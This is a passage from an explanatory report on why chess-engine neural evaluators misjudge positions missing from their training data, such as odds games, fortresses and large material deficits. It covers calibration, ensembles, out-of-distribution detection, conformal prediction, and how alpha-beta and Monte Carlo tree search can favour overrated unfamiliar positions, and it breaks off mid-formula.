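The fine-tuning changed both the positions and the meaning of their labels. The labels are game results, which in ordinary self-play come from two equally strong players but in the odds games come from Leela playing an imitation of a human. A player who is down a knight early would nearly always lose in self-play but may often win against the imitation. The new network could therefore have learned from the unfamiliar positions, the new meaning of the labels, or both.

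Joshi's main experiment separates the effect of the opponent from that of the network. Leela's ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose moves as carefully as Leela does. Joshi's version starts the same way, but after examining an opponent's position a set number of times, it stops refining its prediction of the reply. It then samples the opponent's moves in the proportions it had found by then, including mistakes that a deeper search would reject. Leela's own moves still get the full search. The table gives the percentage of wins at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

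| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search that expects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43 | 36.76 |
| 800 | 35.25 | 57.81 |
| 20,000 | 25.40 | 81.73 |

With ordinary search, extra computing time eventually made the results worse. A search that looks further ahead finds the opponent's best defence to each trap, so it stops setting traps that a weaker opponent would fall into. Extra time did not make the modified search worse. The comparison is between search methods, so the gain at 20,000 positions doesn't show that the network knew more about missing queens. Joshi reports that the method added about 150 Elo in online games against humans.

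The Jerusalem report also suggests that the opponent matters. At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in fast games against some of the world's best grandmasters, compared with 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Human players usually gain about 500 Elo from the extra time, while the difference here was about 600. The larger difference would fit an engine that depends on human mistakes, but the two groups of players were so different that the extra 100 points are weak evidence. A stronger hint is that the rook-odds network used in Jerusalem was a year old. The developers had found no better one since, and their progress came from changes to the search.

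Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds bots, disagrees that they rely only on human weaknesses. In his view, a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because trailing 9 points to 8 is better than trailing 5 to 4. He says that in odds games the bots do far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games, and clearly but less dramatically better against traditional engines, though he gives no figures. Even if he is right, those opponents also make mistakes, so the result would count against the idea that the bots exploit only human weaknesses, but not against the idea that they need to expect errors from their opponents.

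The evidence for the effect of expecting mistakes is better than the evidence for a coverage gap, because Joshi measured that effect directly. The reports about missing bishops and multiple missing pieces suggest that ordinary networks were also inaccurate on these positions, since a failure to expect mistakes would hardly explain why a network failed to account for a missing bishop. To measure the coverage gap, the developers could fine-tune an ordinary network on odds games between two equally strong players. If it then predicted the results of new odds games much better, the improvement would have to come from training on the positions and not from a weaker opponent.

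### Engines that gave away their queens

In the clearest report of an engine giving away material, training data was not the cause. In October 2020, Korzh asked in *How to scale stockfish NNUE score?* why his engine sacrificed its queen for nothing in every game. He had connected the engine to a Stockfish network through Daniel Shawul's library and used the network's scores directly.

This looks just like the two-rooks example, but Korzh eventually concluded that the network's scores already included material and needed no separate correction for it. He reached this conclusion after fixing several bugs and consulting Shawul, who had gained more than 400 Elo by using the library in his own engine. Korzh's first repair had seemed to confirm that the network ignored material. He had multiplied the network's score by 5/4 and added a separate count of the pieces at double weight, and the engine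 then won a sensible game against an older version that used a handwritten evaluator.

Korzh doesn't say in his final post exactly which bug made the engine lose its queens. He mentions that the library returns positive scores when White is better and negative ones when Black is, so he may have reversed the sign for one side. That would make the engine prefer positions in which it was losing. The extra material count could hide such a mistake by outweighing the faulty score, so the success of the repair isn't enough to identify the cause.

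A milder complaint in *stockfish evaluates knight as more than rook* (Blass, Shawul and others, 2021) probably does reflect how the networks score very unequal positions. Uri Blass objected that Stockfish's scores didn't favour positions where it could force mate sooner. A version from between Stockfish 13 and 14 needed more moves to beat opponents that started without a queen than those opponents needed to beat it when it started without one. Shawul replied that nobody should expect a network's score to be a simple sum of piece values, and Tomasz Sobczyk said that search exists to deal with this.

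Stockfish still won those games, so its network had correctly scored the missing queen as decisive. It had difficulty ranking one winning position above another. Once the score has nearly levelled off, small effects of piece placement can reverse the order. H. G. Muller suggested a more useful test, in which one side lacks a knight and the other a rook. The material is then close enough that an error in the pieces' relative values can change which side the engine scores higher.

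## Why the evaluator stays confident, and what can reveal its ignorance

Stockfish's developers learned of its errors in fortresses and endgames only after someone noticed bad play in its games, because its scores didn't reveal the problem. An evaluator's score combines uncertainty about how the game will end with uncertainty about whether the evaluator has learned anything about such positions, and either can produce the same number.

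### Two kinds of uncertainty

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, an evaluator may score a position at 0.5 for different reasons. The position may be a certain draw, or one that each side wins half the time. It may also be unlike anything in the training data, and 0.5 may be what the network returns when its inputs match no learned pattern. A player can rely on the score in the first two cases, but not when it is only a default output.

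Some engines return separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. These distinguish a dead draw (say 1%, 98% and 1%) from a sharp fight (50%, 0% and 50%). But a network with no useful information could also return 50%, 0% and 50%, so the probabilities don't show whether a position is a sharp fight or the network is guessing.

Uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic if it comes from what the model hasn't learned. In chess, which kind applies depends on what the evaluator is predicting. Every position has one fixed result under perfect play, so any uncertainty about that result is epistemic. The result of a game between two fallible players can vary even from the same position, so some uncertainty about it is aleatoric, and more training wouldn't remove it.

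*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a small example of why the output alone can't distinguish randomness from ignorance. The input is either 0 or 1, but every training example has input 0, and its label is a fresh coin flip. At input 1, the label is always the same, but a hidden coin flip decided it before training began. The best possible prediction is 50% at both inputs. At input 0 this is because the label is random, while at input 1 it is only because the label is unknown, and one labelled example there would settle it. A million more examples at input 0 would change neither prediction.

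Even methods built to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately tend to mix them up. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, reviews tests in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did. The epistemic estimates also predicted where human labellers would disagree about as well as the aleatoric estimates did, although the aleatoric estimates should be better at this.

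### Confidence far from the training data

Ignorance would be easier to spot if networks at least returned cautious probabilities on strange inputs. A classifier with two classes usually computes a number z, the difference between the two classes' scores, and turns it into a probability with the logistic function

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This gives σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(10) = 0.99995. If z is a weighted sum of the inputs, multiplying every input by ten also multiplies z by ten. Confidence can therefore rise from 73% to 99.995% just because the input is larger, even if the larger input is far outside the training data.

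Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU classifiers with any number of layers behave this way. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some value of α, the input stays within one of the network's linear pieces, where the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α·(V_k·x) + a_k,

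with fixed weights V_k and a fixed constant a_k. The class with the largest V_k·x pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 1. This happens for almost every direction x, as long as no two classes have identical weights in that piece. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that normal training would produce identical weights unless the output were constant anyway.

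Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant T, but this doesn't help far from the data. With T = 2, the probability at z = 10 falls to σ(5) = 0.993, but doubling the input brings it back to 0.99995. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is high.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance from the input to each training example. Far from all the examples, every score falls towards zero, so each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. By their formula, with two classes, a decay rate of 1 and coefficients whose differences add up to 10, the probabilities are within 0.01 of 50% at any point more than about 2.5 units from every training example. This suits a classifier that can pass an image to a human, but a chess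 program that gave a 50% chance of winning to a position two rooks down would be making the original mistake.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It doesn't directly apply to chess positions either, because an NNUE's inputs are 0 or 1 and can't be scaled up. The theorem also doesn't describe outputs that level off because of layer normalisation or outputs that drift towards a constant.

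High confidence can also be correct, and the theorem doesn't show whether it is. A side that keeps losing pieces without compensation becomes more and more certain to lose, so it is appropriate for an evaluator's confidence to rise towards 1 in that direction.

An evaluator can also be confidently wrong about an ordinary-looking chess position for the simpler reason that it applies a well-supported frequency where that frequency doesn't hold. Suppose all its training positions are level and, as in Stockfish's self-play, more than 98% of the games from them end in draws. A network that learns to predict the result without learning to take material into account will give a draw probability of about 98% even when one side is two rooks down.

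### How an average hides a gap

Developers usually check stated probabilities with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into buckets by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bucket with the share of predictions that were correct, and average the differences:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bucket s) · |accuracy in s − average confidence in s|.

Suppose an evaluator is perfectly calibrated on 99% of positions, but on the remaining 1% it predicts the result with 95% confidence and is right only half the time. If those positions have a bucket to themselves, they add only 0.01 × |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.0045 to the expected calibration error. Good image classifiers typically have calibration errors several times larger, so this one would be unlikely to prompt an investigation.

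Errors inside a bucket can also cancel. Suppose a tenth of the positions in the 95% bucket come from the gap, where accuracy is 50%. If the evaluator is right about all the others, the bucket's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. The bucket then adds nothing to the calibration error, even though 95% is too high for the gap positions and too low for the rest.

The test in these examples includes positions from the gap. A random held-out part of the training data would contain none, so the gap wouldn't affect the calibration error. Calculating the error separately for each type of position would reveal the problem, since the calibration error within the gap is 0.45. But the developers would have to think of the missing type and obtain labelled examples of it.

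Calibration is also a weak test of knowledge. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, note that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always returns the overall frequency of each class. In the hidden-coin example, the 50% prediction at input 1 is also perfectly calibrated over many repetitions of the problem, each with a new hidden coin. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* points out that recalibration can't remove this kind of ignorance, because there is no calibration error to correct.

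### Calibration when the data change

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration methods on altered data. The data included photographs corrupted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity, and records of online advertisements with some entries replaced at random. They tested a plain network, temperature scaling, an ensemble (the averaged predictions of ten separately trained networks), and dropout (the averaged predictions of one network run repeatedly with random units switched off). The table gives calibration errors across the altered versions of each dataset.

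| Method | CIFAR-10 photos, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet photos, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |

Calibration got worse as the changes became more severe. Ensembles held up best on the photographs, and most of the gain came from the first five networks. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't produce the same gain. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

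One of their other tests is closer to a coverage gap, because it uses types that were missing from training. The networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, and the test added sequences from 60 other classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct. (No answer could be correct for the 60 new classes, so a good method would have returned low confidence on them.)

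Newer image classifiers can be underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their probabilities imply. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent design, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 0.038. As the images were corrupted more heavily, the older networks' calibration errors rose and the recent networks' errors fell.

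This improvement came from the recent networks' initial underconfidence and doesn't show that they recognised the corrupted images as unfamiliar. Corruption lowered their accuracy more than their confidence, as it does for older networks. A network with 80% confidence and 90% accuracy becomes perfectly calibrated if its accuracy falls by ten points and its confidence stays the same. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but on the most severe corruptions it raised the error of another recent network, EVA, by 0.034.

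In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied changes that happen in practice, such as a new hospital scanner, a different staining method or photographs from another region. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single ones, starting from a large pretrained model also helped, and doing both gave the best results. Adding a few unrelated texture images to the recalibration data improved single networks' calibration after a change, even for medical scans, but often worsened it for ensembles. When calibration improved on changed data, it often got worse on familiar data.

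These results favour ensembles, but they are averages over test sets in which every image has changed in some way. In normal use, a chess program evaluates mostly familiar positions and a few from the gap in its training data. An ensemble could lower the average calibration error considerably and still be confidently wrong about those few.

### Disagreement between networks

An ensemble can also serve as a detector. The developers train S networks in the same way but with different random starting weights, calculate the average score μ for a position, and measure how far the networks' scores f_s spread around it:

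σ² = Σ (f_s − μ)² / (S − 1).

A large σ should mean that the training data did not determine the score. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar positions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that the method also never compares a new input with the training data. If the networks all learned similar functions, σ can be small even when their shared answer is wrong.

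In the two-weight evaluator s = a·m + b·k, the spread of the ensemble's scores depends on the starting values of a and on whether training penalizes large weights. Training only on positions with level material (m = 0) leaves a at its random starting value in each network, so each network scores a position two rooks down with no attack (m = −10, k = 0) at −10a. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores have a standard deviation of about two pawns around an average near zero. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the spread is only a tenth of a pawn. The true value is −10 in both cases, so the averages are equally wrong, but only the first ensemble has enough spread to give much indication of the error. A penalty on large weights would push a toward zero in every network, so all of them would score the position very close to zero.

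*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves the general version for linear formulas with more weights than training examples. The ensemble's variance on a new input x is

α²·‖P_N x‖²,

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and P_N x is the part of x that lies in directions the training data never covered. In the two-weight example, that part is m, which gives a spread of α·|m|. The formula has an encouraging side, because the spread does grow with the size of the uncovered part. But its scale depends on a training setting, and it matches the real uncertainty only if the starting weights happen to vary as much as the plausible true weights do. Simulations with 256 networks fitted this formula to within a median error of 1.9%.

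The same paper shows that more training can remove nearly all of the signal. In a noisier version of the hidden-coin problem, networks were trained on many instances, each with a new hidden coin. The true epistemic uncertainty at input 1 was 0.368 nats, a unit of information, however long they trained. The estimate from an ensemble of eight networks fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, because the networks had all converged on the best available prediction, 50%, and no longer disagreed. Chess developers usually train on one fixed dataset, so the linear case is probably the better guide to their ensembles, but in both cases the networks agreed despite lacking the relevant information.

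Another reason networks with ReLU units agree is that, when they fit the same data, their predictions continue beyond its edge in nearly straight lines with similar slopes. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble on a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, and tested it at distances outside the training range. Its average error was 2.42, while the disagreement between its networks was only 9% as large. Training more networks of the same design would give a more precise measurement of this disagreement but wouldn't reduce the error.

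*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested ensembles of 100 networks that predicted the energy of arrangements of carbon atoms. The networks had trained on about 4,300 examples of diamond, graphite and graphene. The researchers created variety in four ways: different starting weights, different samples of the data, dropout, and saved copies from different stages of one training run. They then tested the ensembles on properties that took them outside the training data. As the errors grew, the spread of the networks' predictions often levelled off and sometimes shrank.

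These networks used tanh units, whose outputs flatten for large inputs. That may explain the levelling off, since the networks' predictions can't move further apart once each has stopped changing with the input. The outputs of an NNUE's hidden units are also bounded, so an ensemble of NNUEs might show the same pattern for large material deficits.

Ensembles would also slow down a fast chess engine. If doubling the engine's speed adds 50 to 80 Elo, running five networks on every position instead of one would lower its rating by about 115 to 185 Elo. Developers could still run an ensemble offline, on positions from finished games, to look for types of positions that need more training data.

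### Distance and density

A more direct approach is to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. Distances between raw inputs are often unhelpful. A full board without two rooks differs from the normal starting position in only two of 32 pieces, whereas two completely ordinary middlegames can differ in most of them. Detectors therefore usually work with features, the values in one of the network's last hidden layers. One widely used measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is

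d(x) = the smallest value of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) over all classes c,

where h(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the features normally vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data vary little.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used this distance to detect pictures of dogs. The detector's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher distance than a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network gave dogs nearly the same features as cats.

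An evaluator trained only on level positions could fail in the same way. If its weight for material is zero, a quiet position two rooks down has the same learned features as a quiet level one, so the distance between them is zero. The zero weight that makes the evaluator misjudge the position would also make the detector miss it.

Sometimes the features contain the necessary information, but the detector gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues used real unfamiliar images to select the combinations of features that best separated them from familiar ones. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images lowered performance on others, so developers would need to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar images to expect. Performance improved only slowly with larger networks and more varied training data. With the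 largest network tested, even a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an AUROC more than five points below perfect on a difficult set.

The network's own confidence was no better as a detector. Li and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and on average it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other collections. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because one of the collections uses the same three labels. A detector that is good at spotting unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily good at spotting wrong answers, and vice versa.

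Rocha and colleagues give an example where distance from the training data was misleading. They trained on points covering only part of one cycle of a wave, sin(x² + y²). Because the wave repeats, 56.3% of their distant test points had the same true values as points inside the training range. A method that had identified the formula predicted these values with almost no error. On average, these points lay farther from the training data than the other test points, so a distance detector would tend to reject them first, even though they were the ones whose values could be inferred from the training data. A two-rook deficit may be similar if the training data include single-rook deficits.

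A density model instead learns to estimate p(x), the probability of an input under the training distribution, and flags inputs with low values. Li and colleagues object that whether an input came from elsewhere depends on how common it is there as well as how rare it is in training. In their example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2. The correct density model assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although nearly every input near −2 is familiar. It assigns a lower density to a random unfamiliar input than to a random familiar one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, does so 92% of the time, because it assigns lower densities to larger numbers. Choosing the better detector requires knowing that the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right.

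Most middlegame positions in chess are new, so a low probability would be normal. A density model would need to distinguish a harmless new arrangement of pawns from a missing queen.

Developers can instead give a classifier an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, but how well this works depends heavily on the examples they choose for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. By analogy, a chess detector trained on randomly placed pieces might fail to flag a position that is normal except for a missing queen.

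### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a range of scores instead of one score, with a guarantee about how often the range contains the true value. Suppose developers hold out 999 positions with known values and want a range that contains the true value 90% of the time. For each position, they calculate the evaluator's error |y − f(x)|, where y is the known value and f(x) is the evaluator's score, and then find the 900th smallest error, q. For a new position, the range runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

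The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the network is. If the new position comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 90% probability that it is among the smallest 900. The exact condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new position in with the old ones wouldn't change the probabilities.

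A position from a coverage gap breaks this condition. Suppose the held-out positions are all level and q is 0.8 pawns. An evaluator that ignores material gives a score of 0 to a position that is two rooks down, so conformal prediction returns a range from −0.8 to +0.8. This range is as narrow as any other, although the true value is about −10.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If 1% of positions belong to a badly scored type, the ranges can miss the true value for every one of them and still contain it 90% of the time overall, as long as they contain it for 90.9% of the rest. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how the overall success rate falls below the promised level when such a difficult group becomes more common in use than it was among the held-out examples.

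*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to limited changes in the data. Developers specify a set of possible changes in advance, and each input may become at most B times more common. If a type of position rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, B must be at least 10,000. No finite B is large enough for a type with zero probability in the original data, so the guarantee excludes positions in a complete coverage gap.

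*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that a method whose ranges are always finite cannot give the full guarantee under an unknown change. The method has to set its range before the true value is available. If nothing is known about the change, the true values could move outside any finite range, and the earlier data would not reveal this. The rules of chess don't change in that way, but the training data still place no limit on the true values inside a gap, and the method would return the same range whatever those values were. A developer can always guarantee a correct prediction of a game's result by predicting "win, draw or loss", but that prediction gives no information about the result.

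Weaker results are still possible. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) recalibrate a classifier on new, unlabeled images, using its own predictions as labels. This recovered some of the lost reliability in their tests, but the classifier had to return longer lists of possible answers. The method also assumes that each class's appearance changes only to a limited extent, and a classifier that is confidently wrong about a type missing from its training data would supply wrong labels.

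*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version of conformal prediction for data that arrive one at a time. It adjusts its ranges as the true answers come in, and it reaches the guaranteed success rate, averaged over the whole sequence, even if the data change arbitrarily. This would help if every position came from the gap, because the ranges would soon widen. If only one position in a hundred did, the ranges could miss the true answer for all of those positions while the method still reached its guaranteed rate.

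### Checks that don't rely on the network alone

Ensembles, feature distances and conformal ranges all depend on what a network has learned. Knowing the true answer, or having a record of the network's training data, gives better evidence of its ignorance. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) used both. The researchers trained AlphaZero on a game small enough for them to calculate the true result of every legal position, then compared those results with the value head's scores.

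AlphaZero had learned to play this game perfectly, yet many of its scores were wrong. The errors were concentrated in positions it had visited rarely or never during training. Some squared errors were above 3.5, out of a maximum of 4, which for a won position means a score below −0.87. The program's perfect play had hidden these errors because good play seldom reached those positions. A low number of training visits would have been a useful warning, but an ordinary AlphaZero doesn't use visit counts that way.

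In full-size chess, nobody can calculate every result, and counting visits to exact positions is of little use, but a deeper search can sometimes stand in for the true answer. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested AlphaZero on Penrose positions, unnatural arrangements of pieces that are easy for people to understand but difficult for engines. In one drawn position, AlphaZero's value head predicted a win for White after either of the two legal moves. After a search, the estimate dropped to a draw. A developer could have noticed the error by comparing the two estimates, without knowing the true result. However, the search also relies on the value head, so it will confirm a mistake if the value head makes the same one in the positions the search reaches.

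Standard AlphaZero search treats every score alike, whether or not the network trained on similar positions. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) attaches an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to each score and combines these estimates on the way back to the current position, much as it combines the scores. This method performed significantly better than a version that estimated uncertainty without using the search. It still needs an initial estimate for each position it evaluates. If an ensemble supplies that estimate and all its networks score a position as level when the player is two rooks down, the search will treat that score as reliable.

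## How search and bootstrapping favour overvalued unfamiliar positions

A chess program compares the positions it can reach and plays towards the one with the highest score. So even if its evaluator overrates and underrates unfamiliar positions equally often, the program will tend to choose the overrated ones.

### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Suppose a program can choose between 20 moves that lead to familiar positions and one that leads to an unfamiliar position. The familiar moves are all worth 0, and the evaluator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1 pawns. The unfamiliar move is worth −1 pawn, and the error on it has a standard deviation of 2 pawns. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

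The highest of the 20 familiar scores is typically about +0.19. The unfamiliar move scores −1 + 2Z, where Z is a standard normal random number, so the program chooses it with probability

Pr(−1 + 2Z > 0.19) = Pr(Z > 0.59) ≈ 0.28.

When the program does choose the bad move, the move's score averages about +1.4 pawns, though the program is really a pawn behind. If the error on the unfamiliar move had also had a standard deviation of 0.1, the program would practically never have chosen that move, because the error would have had to be about 12 standard deviations above average.

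With five such unfamiliar moves, the chance that the program picks one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.277)⁵, or about 80%. Underestimates don't balance this out, because if the evaluator scores the bad move at −4, the program plays a familiar move, as it should have done anyway.

The 80% figure depends on the errors being independent, and inside a coverage gap they often aren't. An evaluator that ignores material makes the same mistake about every position with two rooks missing. If the five unfamiliar moves all had the same error, the chance of choosing one of them would stay at 28%.

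An evaluator may also return the same default score, say 0, for everything in the gap. If the familiar moves are truly level, at least one of the 20 will almost certainly score above 0, and the program will play it. But if the player is slightly worse and the familiar moves are all worth −0.3, all 20 score below 0 about 97% of the time. The program then chooses the unfamiliar move, even if that move loses two rooks.

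### What looking further ahead changes

Searching deeper helps only under certain conditions. In the example with one unfamiliar move, suppose every position has 20 legal moves. All positions that follow the unfamiliar move are worth −1 and have the large errors, while all positions that follow the familiar moves are worth 0 and have the small ones. The table gives the chance that the program chooses the unfamiliar move.

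| Half-moves searched | Independent errors | One error shared by the whole gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 33% |
| 3 | 98% | 29% |

When the errors are independent, how good a bad move looks depends on who moves last in the search. A search of two half-moves ends with the opponent choosing the reply that scores lowest for the program, so the bad move looks terrible. With a third half-move, the program can nearly always find an overrated position whatever the opponent replies, so the bad move looks good.

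Deeper search can make a program's decisions worse, which researchers call search pathology. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) explains that a program should estimate the value that perfect play would give, but in practice it applies the rule for perfect play to estimated values. For a large class of game trees, the program's choices then become more random as it searches deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

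Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so the independent-errors column can't describe ordinary chess. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found the problem most pronounced when players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluator can return only a few different scores. The problem was not widespread in real games, although some sub-games of chess showed it. A chess position usually resembles the positions one move later, and an evaluator's errors on them are probably similar. The shared-error column, where deeper search makes little difference, is therefore likely to be closer to the truth inside a gap.

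Search can correct the mistake if it continues past the unfamiliar positions to familiar ones. If a player sacrifices a queen and wins one back two moves later, the position in between may be unfamiliar, but the one after it has level material and the evaluator can score it properly. Search can also correct the mistake by reaching a position whose exact value is known, such as checkmate or an endgame in a published table.

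Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured how much a single move can change a network's score. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's policy head got wrong, 87% of which involved a sacrifice. The value head gave the side to move an average winning chance of 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. Sandmann and colleagues point out that Leela's search finds these solutions only because the value head scores the position after the move correctly. Otherwise, the search would abandon the move.

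However, the researchers kept only puzzles in which the policy head gave more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves, so these were favourable cases in which Leela already handled the rest of the solution well. They suggest that the mistakes come from learned patterns that suit most training positions but fail in rare tactical ones, but they didn't count similar positions in Leela's training data.

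Search doesn't help when every continuation leads to more positions of a kind missing from the training data. In a fortress like the one Stockfish misjudged, neither side can make progress, so the search keeps reaching positions with the same wrong score. Threefold repetition would give a draw, but the side with more material can often avoid it by varying its moves. The draw under the 50-move rule can then be up to 100 half-moves away.

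Whether search reveals a two-rook deficit depends on the position. Against a bare king, two rooks can force mate within seven moves, which a modern program easily finds. On a nearly full board, the side with the extra rooks may need dozens of moves to win, and an evaluator that ignores material can score every position before then as level.

### Alpha-beta search

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which gives the same result as examining every move but skips branches that can't affect it. Suppose the program has found a move worth +0.2. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that reduces its score to −0.5. It can reject the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because checking them could only lower the score further or leave it unchanged.

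Alpha-beta search scores a move by evaluating a single position, the one reached if both sides make the choices that look best. Silver and colleagues argue that the search therefore carries the biggest errors up to the position where the program has to choose. They made this argument to explain why AlphaZero, whose neural network could make unexpected errors, used a different search.

Their argument applies better to widespread errors than to isolated ones. For a bad move to look good after three half-moves, each of the opponent's 20 replies must allow at least one overrated position. In the example, about 29% of the scores inside the gap are high enough, so nearly every reply does. If only 1% were high enough, each reply would have an 18% chance of allowing one, and the chance that all 20 did would be far below one in a billion. Alpha-beta search therefore rejects bad moves reliably when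 the evaluator makes occasional large mistakes, but not when it misjudges a whole type of position.

Isolated errors can still make the program undervalue a good move. In a search two half-moves deep, a single reply that the evaluator wrongly scores as excellent for the opponent is enough to make the program reject the move.

Real programs also skip branches that might have mattered. Silver and colleagues describe several rules Stockfish used for this, including one that assumes a limit on how much a position's score can change. Others reduce the search depth after moves that seem unpromising. Because such rules depend partly on the evaluator, a wrong score can also stop the search before it reaches the position that would have corrected it.

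### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one new position at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly picks the move a with the largest value of

A(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

until it reaches a position it hasn't scored yet. A(a) is the average score found after the move so far, p(a) the probability from the policy head, n(a) the number of times the search has tried the move, N the total for all moves from that position, and c a constant. The value head scores the new position, and the search adds this score to the averages of all the moves that led there. In the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

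*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search look strikingly similar when both are written as repeated paths through the tree. Alpha-beta passes back upper and lower bounds on a position's value, while Monte Carlo tree search passes back counts of visits and wins. AlphaZero uses the value head's scores in place of wins.

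Averaging works well against independent errors, which tend to cancel out over many positions, as Silver and colleagues point out. Suppose the value head scores a bad move at +0.8, where +1 is a certain win, but correctly scores every position after it at −0.5. The move's average drops to 0.15 after the second visit and below zero after the third, and the search soon turns to other moves. If the value head also scores all the later positions at +0.8, further visits don't lower the average, and the program plays the bad move.

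Averaging also works less well than it would on a random sample of positions. The search returns most often to high-scoring moves, so overrated positions make up a larger share of the average than they should.

A move that starts with too low a score or policy probability may get too few visits for the search to correct the error. In a chess problem described in *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a capture that its policy head had given a probability of 15.8%. The winning first move had a policy probability of 7.4% and received 7.4% of the search. The solution included a sacrifice by a side that was already behind in material, so Leela could not rate the line highly until its search reached the checkmate.

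*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a similar failure in a game between Leela and Stockfish 12, and adds that an alpha-beta search would typically find such a forced mate almost instantly. Alpha-beta search can find the mate even if the early positions in the line look unpromising, as long as it searches the line deeply enough. Both cases involve underrated moves, and neither shows that missing training data caused the error.

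A branch that looks too good can also delay the search elsewhere. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) analyses a simple tree with two choices at every point. The solution lies on one side, and a small reward near the start attracts the search to the other. If the reward is α and the solution is d levels down, an AlphaZero-style search needs at least

(α · 2^(d−1))²

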